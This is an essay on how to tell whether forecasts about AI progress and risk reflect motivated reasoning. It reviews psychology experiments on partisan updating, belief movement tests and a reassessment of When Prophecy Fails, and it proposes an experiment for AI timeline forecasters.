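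Some people even move away from a position after hearing a message in favor of it. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight appeals for government action on climate change. None increased support, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath explain that this reaction can make sense if listeners think the speaker is well informed and wants the opposite of what they want. A person who becomes less worried about AI after hearing a warning from an AI company may be reasoning similarly. If she thinks companies issue warnings mainly when they need to impress investors, she can learn something about the company's finances from a new warning, but very little about the danger.

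People who are trying to be accurate can also end up badly wrong. Druckman and McGrath describe a study in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree. They think motivated reasoning about the climate is hard to identify, with little clear evidence either way, and they don't conclude that it is rare.

A critic could test whether distrust of a source explains someone's doubts about a finding by showing that person the same finding from a source they already trust. If they accept it, distrust of the original source probably caused the doubts. If they find a new fault in it, distrust becomes a weaker explanation, although a strong prior may still justify the doubts.

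Experimenters can also change people's goals without changing their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath describe a study by Toby Bolsen and colleagues about a 2007 American energy law. Some participants learned that Democrats supported the law, and others that Republicans did. Without a request to be accurate, people supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. When the researchers told people they would have to justify their position, the endorsements no longer made a difference. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups had different priors, so the change in goal probably mattered. But a request for reasons may also make people read more carefully, and people who rely on a party label may be saving time rather than protecting their party.

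### Do clever people rationalise better?

Critics sometimes suggest that the many very intelligent people who argue about AI are only better at defending what they already believe. Some experiments seem to support this. In one from 2013, the legal scholar Dan Kahan gave people a test of analytic thinking, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and told others that sceptics do. People on the left and right tended to call the test valid when they were told that their own side scored higher, and the highest scorers showed this tendency most.

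Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that reversing which side does better in such designs also reverses which result fits people's prior beliefs about the two sides. The high scorers may have relied more on those beliefs without caring more about their party's reputation.

Their own experiment let them calculate how much each person's beliefs should change. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, half of them true, and asked how likely each was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was correct two times out of three. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%, because the signal doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1. If people moved too far on news that suited their party and not far enough on news that didn't, that would indicate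 political bias.

People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended closer to the Bayesian answer on both welcome and unwelcome signals. Low scorers moved too little on the welcome signals and too much on the unwelcome ones. High scorers moved more on the welcome signals and less on the unwelcome ones, which sounds like bias but brought them closer to the correct answer. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017), whose design Tappin and colleagues adapted, describes its participants as "cautious Bayesians".

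These results count against treating intelligence as a sign of rationalisation, but the evidence people were given was very simple. A single word with a known accuracy gives a clever person little to argue with. The evidence about AI includes long papers, disputed benchmarks and analogies with earlier technologies, which give them much more to argue with. The design also takes people's first answers as given, so it can't detect a motive that had already influenced them.

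Tappin and colleagues describe another reason for caution, from an experiment Kunda published in 1987. Women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They criticised the research more than other readers did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Someone who publicly criticises a study of AI progress may likewise have shortened their timelines because of it. The probabilities they gave before and after reading the study are better evidence of whether it changed their view than the tone of their criticism.

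### Messages that should change nothing

Thaler designed an experiment that removed both priors and ordinary evidence. He told participants, for example, that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them what it was in 2016. He expected Republicans to prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one.

Participants first gave their median estimate of the answer, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a participant said 50. The computer then randomly chose either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, without revealing which. The participant saw a message saying that the answer was greater than 50 or less than 50, and estimated the chance that it came from the truthful source. Participants could earn more by giving accurate answers.

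The message should not change how much she trusts the source. Her median is 50, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that the true figure is higher. A truthful source would therefore have a 50% chance of saying "greater", and so would the lying source, which says "greater" whenever the true figure is lower. The likelihood ratio is 1 for either message.

Different priors can't explain a difference in trust, because each person's median already reflects their prior. A Republican who thinks crime rose sharply might give a median of 70, and he will then read that the answer is either greater or less than 70. If he still trusts "greater" more than "less", something besides his prior is affecting his judgment.

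In Thaler's experiment, about 1,000 people who passed attention checks judged how likely messages on nine political topics were to be true. On average, they rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than unwelcome ones. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants also put more trust in messages that they had scored higher on the quiz than they had guessed. A repeat a year later with new participants confirmed the main results.

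The participants also trusted false messages about politics 6 points more than true ones. Their wrong guesses tended to favor their party, and a false message tells someone who guessed too high that the answer is even higher.

Thaler considered several other explanations. One is that people were only expressing support for their party, without believing what they wrote. If they had been Bayesians doing this, their first guess would already have included that support. But the half who gave a second guess after the message were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Another explanation is that people guessed hastily at first and moved closer to their party's view when they thought again. Thaler can't fully exclude this, but people spent about as long on the unwelcome messages as on the welcome ones.

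The effect was small for a single message. On average, people gave welcome messages about a 62% chance of being true and unwelcome ones about 53%. In the formula, the wish multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and divided them by about 1.2 for an unwelcome one. It would take about six effects of this size in the same direction to triple the odds, as the investor's wish did in the earlier example. People who follow AI closely see six pieces of news in a morning, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effects compound in this way.

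### Hope, dread and money

In the dispute about AI, people often attribute optimism to hope and pessimism to fear. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) used the same design to test whether people believe things because they are pleasant. The questions covered topics such as infant mortality, global poverty and the survival of children with leukaemia. People rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference well within the margin of error. The same participants favoured news that suited their party by 5.3 points and news that flattered their own performance by 8.5 points.

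This suggests that a critic should give more weight to a forecaster's reputation and allegiances than to whether the forecast is hopeful or grim. But the hopeful and grim facts in Thaler's study were about other people, so the result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning when people's own future is at stake. A forecast that AI will kill everyone includes the forecaster and their family.

Money has a less consistent effect. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) compared the same people with and without a financial stake in the answer, which keeps their other characteristics fixed. Participants saw two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y that contained purple and orange balls in different proportions. The computer picked a cart and an urn and drew a ball. Participants saw only the ball's colour and estimated the probability that it came from urn X. The same colour could be evidence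 for X if the ball came from one cart and for Y if it came from the other.

In some rounds participants earned more if the urn was X, which raised their reported belief in X by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The increase was only 0.5 points for most people, who weighed both carts as Bayes' rule requires, but 8.4 points for the roughly one in six who acted as if the ball had come from whichever cart explained it best. According to Qiao, the larger increase occurs because a preference can make such people switch from one cart to the other, which changes their conclusion abruptly.

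Forecasts about AI also depend on competing explanations of the same facts. Given the same rapid gains on benchmarks, a forecaster who extends the trend predicts a transformation within years, while one who assumes offices and regulators will adapt at their usual pace predicts a slower change. Qiao's result suggests that a financial stake may influence a forecaster who commits to one of these explanations more than one who gives weight to both. Other experiments with payments have had mixed results, and some found no bias toward the outcome that paid more.

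### Changing the order of the evidence

Thaler's messages are artificial, because nobody learns about AI from a source that is certain to be either always right or always wrong. Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, and they based it on the order in which people receive that information.

For a person who follows Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference to the final belief. If one piece of evidence doubles the odds and another triples them, odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4 in either order. This holds even when one piece changes the meaning of another, provided that the person eventually learns both. But someone who learns which conclusion they want to believe before reading the evidence can screen it as they read, whereas someone who learns this afterwards has already taken the evidence in.

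In the first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real proposals from American state ballots. One would have introduced ranked-choice voting in Colorado, letting voters list candidates in order of preference. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, which came before the endorsements half the time and after them otherwise.

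The results showed much of what critics usually call motivated reasoning. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party, while a reason in favour raised it by only about 5 compared with a reason against. People also found reasons more persuasive when they matched their existing opinion. But the endorsements had no more effect when they came first. The estimated change was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about one point. People seem to have treated the endorsement as information about whether they would like the proposal, which is reasonable for anyone who usually agrees with their party.

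The second study used another 1,500 people and three proposals, this time without endorsements. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against each proposal, and promised a bonus if the argument was more persuasive than another participant's. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing. Some learned which side they would argue before reading, and the others learned afterward.

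Arguing a side changed people's own opinions. Among those who learned their side after reading the material, people who argued for a proposal ended up about 7 percentage points more likely to vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who learned their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12 points. Both groups read the same kind of material and wrote the same kind of argument, so the larger gap came from knowing the side while reading.

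The researchers tested participants' memory to find out how this happened. They expected people to remember convenient facts better, but the tests showed no clear effect. Participants also reported their opinions after each piece of information, and by this measure, about half of the extra gap appeared while they were reading. People who knew their side early may have changed their minds twice, once on hearing their assignment and once while writing, so biased reading may not explain all of the difference.

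Earlier experiments on assigned advocacy mostly agree. Little and Nunnari cite a 1995 study of fairness judgments in bargaining by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, and a field experiment by Peter Schwardmann and colleagues at two international debating competitions. In this line of research, people's beliefs tend to move toward the side they have to argue, often by a large amount. The effect is usually larger when they know their side before they see the evidence, though one study of consumer choices found no such difference. Yunhao Zhang and David Rand found that paying people to attend to certain information changed their beliefs about as much as giving them a side to argue. So advocates may persuade themselves just by spending more time on the material that helps them, without any wish to be deceived.

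Little and Nunnari's results don't show that group loyalty is harmless, because their experiment required ballot proposals on which neither party had a settled position. Thaler asked about subjects the parties had fought over for years, such as gun laws and racial discrimination, and found an effect of party. AI may be closer to Thaler's topics for people who have spent years in a community that worries about it or ridicules it, and closer to the ballot proposals for everyone else.

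### Advocates and onlookers

In the second study, the effect of arguing varied little with party, strength of attachment or prior opinion. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that a person's situation matters more than their character. They also suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, though they haven't tested this on politicians.

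If the same holds for AI, the people most at risk of motivated reasoning are those who argue about the technology for a living or for an audience, such as company policy staff, safety campaigners, columnists known for debunking AI, and researchers who defend a published timeline. Many read each new result already knowing which side they will have to defend. A reader who has never written about AI has less need to use the result in an argument, and may therefore weigh it more evenly than a specialist with a public position.

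The specialist may still have the better forecast, because they know far more. A gap of 12 points between people on opposite sides is small compared with the disagreements over AI, where one expert may say 1% and another 90%. The experiments also assigned people to sides at random, whereas people who argue about AI mostly chose their side because they already believed it, so most of their disagreement may have existed before they began arguing.

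### A proposal for testing AI timelines

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that applies Thaler's design to AI timelines, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss. A proposal for such an experiment follows.

The main difficulty is that the design needs questions with known answers, and nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers could instead ask a panel of forecasters what year they expect some milestone, such as an AI system that can do any remote office job, and keep the results private. Participants would then guess the panel's median year. Other questions could cover obscure facts that bear on timelines, such as the number of months between two scores on a little-known benchmark. A few neutral questions, such as the length of a river, would show how people respond when they don't care about the answer.

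A participant who guesses 2034 would see a message saying that the panel's answer is earlier, or that it is later, from a source that either always tells the truth or always lies. As in the original, the message should not affect her trust in the source. If people who have publicly predicted early arrival trust "earlier" messages more than "later" ones, and people who have publicly predicted late arrival do the opposite, their commitments are probably affecting how they judge information.

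The experiment could also show which of two opposing motives is stronger. A safety researcher who expects AI to kill everyone by 2035 has good reason to hope for a later date, but their reputation depends on an early one. Thaler's two studies together suggest that reputation would be the stronger motive. If such researchers trusted "later" more, critics who accuse them of wanting their own predictions to come true would be wrong about the direction of the bias.

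Two hundred specialists might be enough to detect a gap of 9 percentage points. In Thaler's experiment, about 7,900 judgments on political topics produced a standard error of 0.6 points. If the specialists' answers varied about as much and each specialist judged ten messages, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. For one person judging ten messages, it would be about 17 points, so even a well-run experiment of this kind couldn't show whether a particular forecaster is biased.

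## Signs in the argument and in how it changes

Some patterns in what a forecaster publishes, and in how it changes, suggest motivated reasoning. Each pattern also has an innocent explanation, and none is conclusive, because motivated reasoning can look exactly like reasoning from an unusual prior. A pattern is a useful sign only if it appears more often in motivated arguments than in honest ones.

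### Uneven scrutiny

People often examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave two invented studies to 48 students, half of whom strongly supported the death penalty and half of whom strongly opposed it. One study concluded that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The researchers varied which research method went with which conclusion, so a better method can't explain the students' preferences. The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. After reading both, supporters said they supported the penalty more and opponents said they opposed it more.

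The uneven ratings could be honest. Suppose a reader gives 80% to the claim that AI tools speed up programmers. She thinks that half of all studies on the subject are sound, that sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that flawed ones do so 50% of the time. She should then put the chance that a study is sound at 60% if it supports the claim and 34% if it contradicts it. But a contradicting study should still lower her estimate of the claim to 63%, and a supporting one should then return it to 80%, so reading one of each gives her no reason to be more confident than before.

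So the students' reports of moving apart are the more suspicious result, but also the weaker one, because the researchers asked students how much they had changed instead of measuring it. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people and got almost the same answers when they used the original analysis. They also randomly gave other participants different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, and these people moved toward the evidence they received, whichever side they had started on. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent.

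Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experimenters had used arguments too dull to provoke anyone. In two experiments, they showed 262 students arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaign groups and asked the students to set their feelings aside. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, argued against opposing ones, and preferred to read their own side when they could choose. Their attitudes, measured before and after, also became more extreme, especially among students with strong views and good political knowledge.

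That is better evidence of polarisation, but the researchers measured the students' existing attitudes rather than assigning them, so a strong prior could still explain much of the uneven scrutiny. Questions about gun control also involve values, so there is no correct answer to compare the students' views with.

Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and try harder to refute them. An honest person with a strong prior would do the same, so the length of a rebuttal is a poor sign of motivated reasoning. A better sign is that a writer counts a flaw against one study and overlooks it in another. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. A believer in AI might object that 16 people are too few, and then quote three enthusiastic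 programmers. A doubter might cite the trial without mentioning its size, and then dismiss a favourable trial as too small. Either may have a further reason for treating the evidence differently, so it's worth checking whether they give one.

### Answers that all fall on one side

Debates about AI involve several largely separate questions: how fast it will improve, whether developers can control it, what it will do to jobs, how much its water use matters and whether regulation would work. Someone who dislikes the technology companies may answer all of them against the industry, saying that AI is weak, uncontrollable, disastrous for workers and the environment, and in need of strict laws. An investor may answer all of them in its favor, saying that AI is extremely powerful, easy to control, good for workers, uses little water and is best left unregulated.

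Each list contains two claims that seem to conflict. The doubter says AI is feeble but will destroy many jobs, and the investor says it is powerful enough to justify the share price but too harmless to regulate. The doubter could reasonably reply that employers will replace people with worse systems to save money, and the investor that a technology can be valuable without being dangerous. But a writer who has never noticed the tension probably didn't reach the two conclusions by thinking about them together.

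Answers can also line up without motivated reasoning because one belief supports several of them. Someone who expects very fast progress has reason to expect both more job losses and less time to make the systems safe. People who take up a cause are also an unusual sample, since a person who thinks AI is dangerous but that nobody can do anything about it has little reason to campaign. Even if the five answers were coin tosses, one person in 16 would land entirely on one side, and those people may well write the most. The sign is stronger when the questions have no logical connection, such as how much water a data centre uses and whether a model can prove a theorem.

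### Moving definitions and missing cruxes

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue played by searching through enormous numbers of positions, so its success taught people something about chess, and Hofstadter said openly that he had changed his mind. Both facts count against treating his reversal as a doubter moving the goalposts, although it resembles that.

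People with high expectations of AI can change a definition too. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner, and matter much less, than most people thought. It's hard to see how machines that met the charter's definition could matter so little, so he may have had a lower standard in mind. He may also have come to think that society adapts slowly even to very capable machines, in which case he was changing his forecast rather than his definition.

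An honest revision usually affects the person's other forecasts. Anyone who decides that a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure reasoning should also stop citing low scores on it as proof that AI can't reason. The direction of repeated revisions matters too. People often find that a test was badly designed only after a machine has passed it, but a doubter who has changed their standard five times, each time to exclude the latest result, probably didn't find a separate flaw each time.

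A related sign is that the person can't name a crux, a question whose answer would change their view on the larger dispute. Someone worried about AI may treat an AI's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. A doubter may say AI doesn't really understand anything, but be unable to describe a task that would show understanding. In both cases, no result could lower the person's confidence.

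Some people honestly hold a view that has no single crux because it rests on many small considerations. It's fairer to ask them what would change their estimate by five percentage points. Someone who fears a deceptive AI can still name a crux, such as whether researchers can reliably detect deception that they have deliberately trained into a model.

### Excuses after a failed forecast

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes what experts said after their forecasts about world politics had failed. Few simply admitted that they had been wrong. He recorded seven defences, which experts used more after failures than after successes. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power were especially likely to believe that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. The table below adds AI examples and conditions to his list.

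| Defence | AI example | Legitimate when |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I said AGI by 2027 if spending on chips kept doubling" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | "Progress would have stalled without the government's money" | The shock was hard to foresee and large enough to change the result |
| It almost happened | "The AI bubble nearly burst last spring" | Independent evidence shows that it was close |
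| Wrong only on timing | "AI will replace these workers, just later than I said" | The original forecast gave later dates a real probability |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody could have foreseen this breakthrough" | The forecaster had expressed the same uncertainty beforehand |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early than too late" | The forecaster presented it as a precaution, not as the likeliest outcome |
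| Unlikely things happen | "I gave it 5%, and sometimes the 5% comes up" | About 5% of the forecaster's other 5% events also happen |

The timing defence comes up often in arguments about AI. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had been speaking only of image analysis. His mention of ten years partly supports the timing defence. The narrower claim about images is harder to accept, because advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI will take over most of their job.

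Doubters can defend a forecast by saying that it was about something else. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. AI systems then improved quickly, and Marcus has defended the essay by saying that the faults it described, such as unreliability, were still there. His defence has some basis, because the essay did discuss those faults. But most people would take the title as a forecast that progress would slow, and he chose a vivid phrase that could mean either.

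A forecaster can keep pushing back her date and still be honest. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. Her median date is then always between six and seven years away, so it moves back a year for every year that passes without AGI. However, those years should also make her doubt the 10%. If she had initially thought that 10% a year and 2% a year were equally plausible, five years without AGI should reduce her confidence in the higher rate from 50% to about 40%. The timing defence is suspicious when a forecaster changes only the date.

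### When Prophecy Fails

Critics sometimes predict that people who fear AI will believe harder after a predicted date proves wrong, as members of doomsday cults supposedly do. The usual source for this idea is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who announced that aliens had told her a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

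No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now contacted newspapers and looked for converts, and the most committed kept their faith. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflict between their beliefs, or between their beliefs and actions, uncomfortable and change one or the other to reduce it.

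*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers and concludes that the book's central claims were false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, Martin's most important follower, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the psychologists' notes describe him pressing five teenagers to accept that they were among the saved. After the prophecy failed, the group soon dissolved. By 1955 Martin was telling the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

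The psychologists also influenced the events they were studying. Martin had given Riecken a special spiritual status as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked her first attempt at an explanation and left the house. She wrote the message about the flood only after he came back and said his doubts were gone.

Kelly also finds that the psychologists judged similar events by different standards. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, which the book treats as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, which the book presents as an example of energetic recruiting.

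Kelly has strong evidence about the earlier recruiting and Riecken's interference, but weaker evidence about what the believers thought afterwards. Much of that weaker evidence is that their later writings don't mention the prophecy, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. Laughead suggested that maybe "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a reinterpretation of the failure than an admission of it. Still, Kelly cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies generally didn't increase recruiting and often reduced it.

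The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* reproduces a reply in which a defender of the theory points to many other studies and notes that Festinger and his colleagues expected belief to intensify only under five conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argues that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a better example of the effect than the cult, since their prediction failed and they then promoted the theory vigorously.

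Readers therefore shouldn't assume that a missed date will make people worried about AI more certain, or that a breakthrough will make doubters more stubborn. They will have to look at what each person says afterwards.

### Galef's tests

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the writer Julia Galef recommends several thought experiments for catching bias in one's own thinking. A reader can also try them on someone else's argument, but then has to guess how that person would answer.

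The double standard test asks whether you judge other people by a standard you wouldn't apply to yourself or your own side. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) gives the example of a Democrat who considered his party's plan to abolish the filibuster, a way for a minority in the US Senate to block a vote, and admitted that he would have disliked a similar tactic from George W. Bush. The test also applies to people who claim that AI executives warn of catastrophe only to sell their products. They can ask whether they would also dismiss an executive who said that AI was safe, since safety sells products too. If so, they should treat executives' statements as uninformative in both directions, rather than treat the warnings as evidence against danger.

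Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* describes the outsider test as asking whether you would reach a different conclusion without your present background. A researcher who has said for years that AGI will arrive by 2030 could imagine being replaced tomorrow by a successor with no published forecasts. If the successor would predict 2038 from the same evidence, the researcher may be keeping the earlier date because of those past statements. But the researcher might also know things that the successor would take years to learn.

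In the conformity test, you imagine that the people around you no longer share your view. Suppose someone whose friends all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20% also says 20%. If the friends changed to 2% without giving reasons, would this person do the same? An academic in a department where everyone dismisses AI as hype can ask the same question. Moving part of the way toward the friends' new estimate is reasonable if they are informed, because their opinion is evidence, but moving all the way suggests that the person had no independent grounds.

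The selective sceptic test is to consider how credible you would find the evidence if it supported the other side. For example, someone might claim that AI has no effect on productivity because a survey of managers found none. They can imagine that the same managers had reported large gains. If the obvious objection would then be that managers don't know how to measure productivity, the survey was never good evidence for either side. Internet Infidels' reviewer considers this a variation on the double standard test, but it is easier to use on published arguments because the evidence is there to examine.

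Finally, you can use the status quo test, which means considering whether you would choose the present situation if it weren't already in place. Someone who opposes licences for large AI models could imagine that licences had been required for ten years, and consider whether they would vote to abolish the requirement. A supporter of a pause could imagine that one was already in force and consider whether they would keep it. Change takes effort and carries risks, so preferring whatever exists can be sensible. The test also concerns choices more than forecasts, so it is better at revealing bias about AI policy than about when AGI will arrive.

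### Forecasts that move too much

When someone publishes a probability and revises it over time, a reader can check the revisions without knowing what evidence prompted them. The method comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule and starts from an accurate prior, the two are equal on average:

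expected movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

The proof takes one line. If a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

As in the earlier example of the $1 billion accident, a rational forecaster's estimate today equals the average of her possible later estimates. So *q* equals *p* on average, and the right-hand side averages to zero.

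For example, a person waiting for two coin tosses gives a 25% chance to two heads. Her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so her average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

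Now suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2032. She goes up to 50% after an impressive new model, back to 30% after a disappointing report from companies that use it, and then through the same cycle again. Each of the four changes is 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so her total movement is 0.16. From 30%, a rational forecaster's movement should average 0.21 over the whole life of the question. Her forecasts have already moved about three quarters of that amount, but her uncertainty is still 0.21, as it was at the start.

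This may still be bad luck. A rational forecaster at 30% can reach 50% at most 60% of the time, since otherwise her average would be above 30%. Likewise, she can fall from 50% to 30% at most about 71% of the time. The chance of two full cycles can be as high as 18%. One of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas requires movement of about 2.5, or some 60 swings of this size, to reject rationality with 95% confidence from a single series that starts at 30%. They describe such limits as very conservative, but a few swings plainly aren't enough. A critic can also mislead by showing only the most erratic of many forecasters.

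Luck averages out over many series. Augenblick and Rabin suggest comparing average movement with the average fall in uncertainty once the total movement reaches at least 3, which would take about 19 series like hers. They made this comparison for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so moving too much seems to be a lasting habit.

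A person's forecasts can swing back and forth without a motive. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Anyone who follows AI news sees a great deal of weak evidence, and could keep overreacting to it without preferring any particular answer.

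The test can also miss a motivated forecaster. Someone who ignores unwelcome evidence may revise their forecasts too little, and a single steady series of forecasts can't show this, because steady progress toward certainty is sometimes rational. Augenblick and Rabin note that a better test for motivated beliefs would probably look for bias toward the answer the person wants, but that requires knowing in advance which answer they want.

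A sudden jump can be more revealing than steady movement. A rational forecaster who gives a probability of 2% would later rise to 60% at most one time in 30. If a doubter says 2% for years and then says 60%, the earlier figure was probably too confident. But again, a critic could have picked this doubter out of hundreds, and in a group that large a few rational forecasters could make the same jump.

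Many AI forecasters publish a date instead of a probability, and the test doesn't work on dates alone. Someone whose expected year for AGI goes from 2030 to 2027 and then to 2035 may be erratic, or may have thought such a wide range of dates plausible that these changes are small by comparison. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values can be likely for some rational person. To check such a forecaster, a reader needs the range as well as the date, or a probability for a fixed year.

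### Adding up the signs

Several weak signs can make a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that a forecast is seriously motivated, then finds two independent signs, each twice as likely to appear in a seriously motivated forecast as in one that isn't. The odds of serious motivation rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such signs appear in motivated and honest arguments about AI.

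If the second sign only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 6:7, or 46%. It is easy to count the same fault twice. A forecaster who says after a failure that AGI has arrived, properly understood, has changed a definition and made an excuse, but both are part of one suspicious act. Similarly, a forecaster with a double standard about evidence will also fail the selective sceptic test, because both signs describe the same fault. An unexplained change of definition and an unrelated habit of ignoring small samples on one side are closer to being independent.

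Signs that a reader looked for and didn't find are also evidence. Suppose each sign appears in 60% of motivated arguments and 30% of honest ones. Finding a sign doubles the odds that the argument is motivated, and not finding it multiplies those odds by 40/70, or about 0.57. A reader who starts with a 30% probability that the argument is motivated, checks for five independent signs and finds two should lower that probability to 24%. A critic who counted only the two signs found would raise it to 63%.

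## Signs in the forecaster's circumstances

After checking a forecaster's arguments, critics usually look at who pays the forecaster, who their friends are and what they have said in public for years. These facts are easy to find but also to misread. People who work in AI safety tend to fear AI, and people who invest in AI tend to expect great things of it, but these tendencies would exist even if jobs and shareholdings never changed anyone's mind.

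### Distortion and selection

A safety researcher's job may distort their view of AI, or they may have chosen the job because they already feared AI, which is a selection effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning graduates, 100 think AI might well cause a catastrophe. Thirty of those 100 go into safety work, and so do 18 of the other 900. Even if nobody changes their mind, worried people make up 30 of the 48 safety staff, or about 63%, compared with 10% of all the graduates.

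If selection explains why the 48 agree, the fear may still be right, but a visitor can learn very little from their agreement beyond who applied. Distortion is more serious for a forecast, because the job has then moved their estimates away from the evidence.

Timing helps to separate selection from distortion. Under selection, new staff are already as worried as their colleagues when they start, whereas under distortion they become more worried afterwards. But three years of studying a real danger would also make them more worried, so a critic has to consider learning as well. People who leave can help to separate learning from distortion, because worry caused by the salary should fade once the salary stops, while worry based on knowledge should last longer.

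Selection can produce very large gaps between groups' forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers was 5% in the 2023 survey that the question came from. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

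### Do extinction warnings serve the companies?

Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that journalists let it by assuming the people who build a technology know best. Besides the accusations about share prices and regulation, Alexander reports one that the companies talk about extinction to distract the public from plagiarism and water use.

Alexander argues that people outside the companies worry no less than people inside them, that executives started warning before they had anything to sell, and that people who gave up their shares did not lose interest in the subject. If a company's interests produced the warnings, the opposite should be true in each case.

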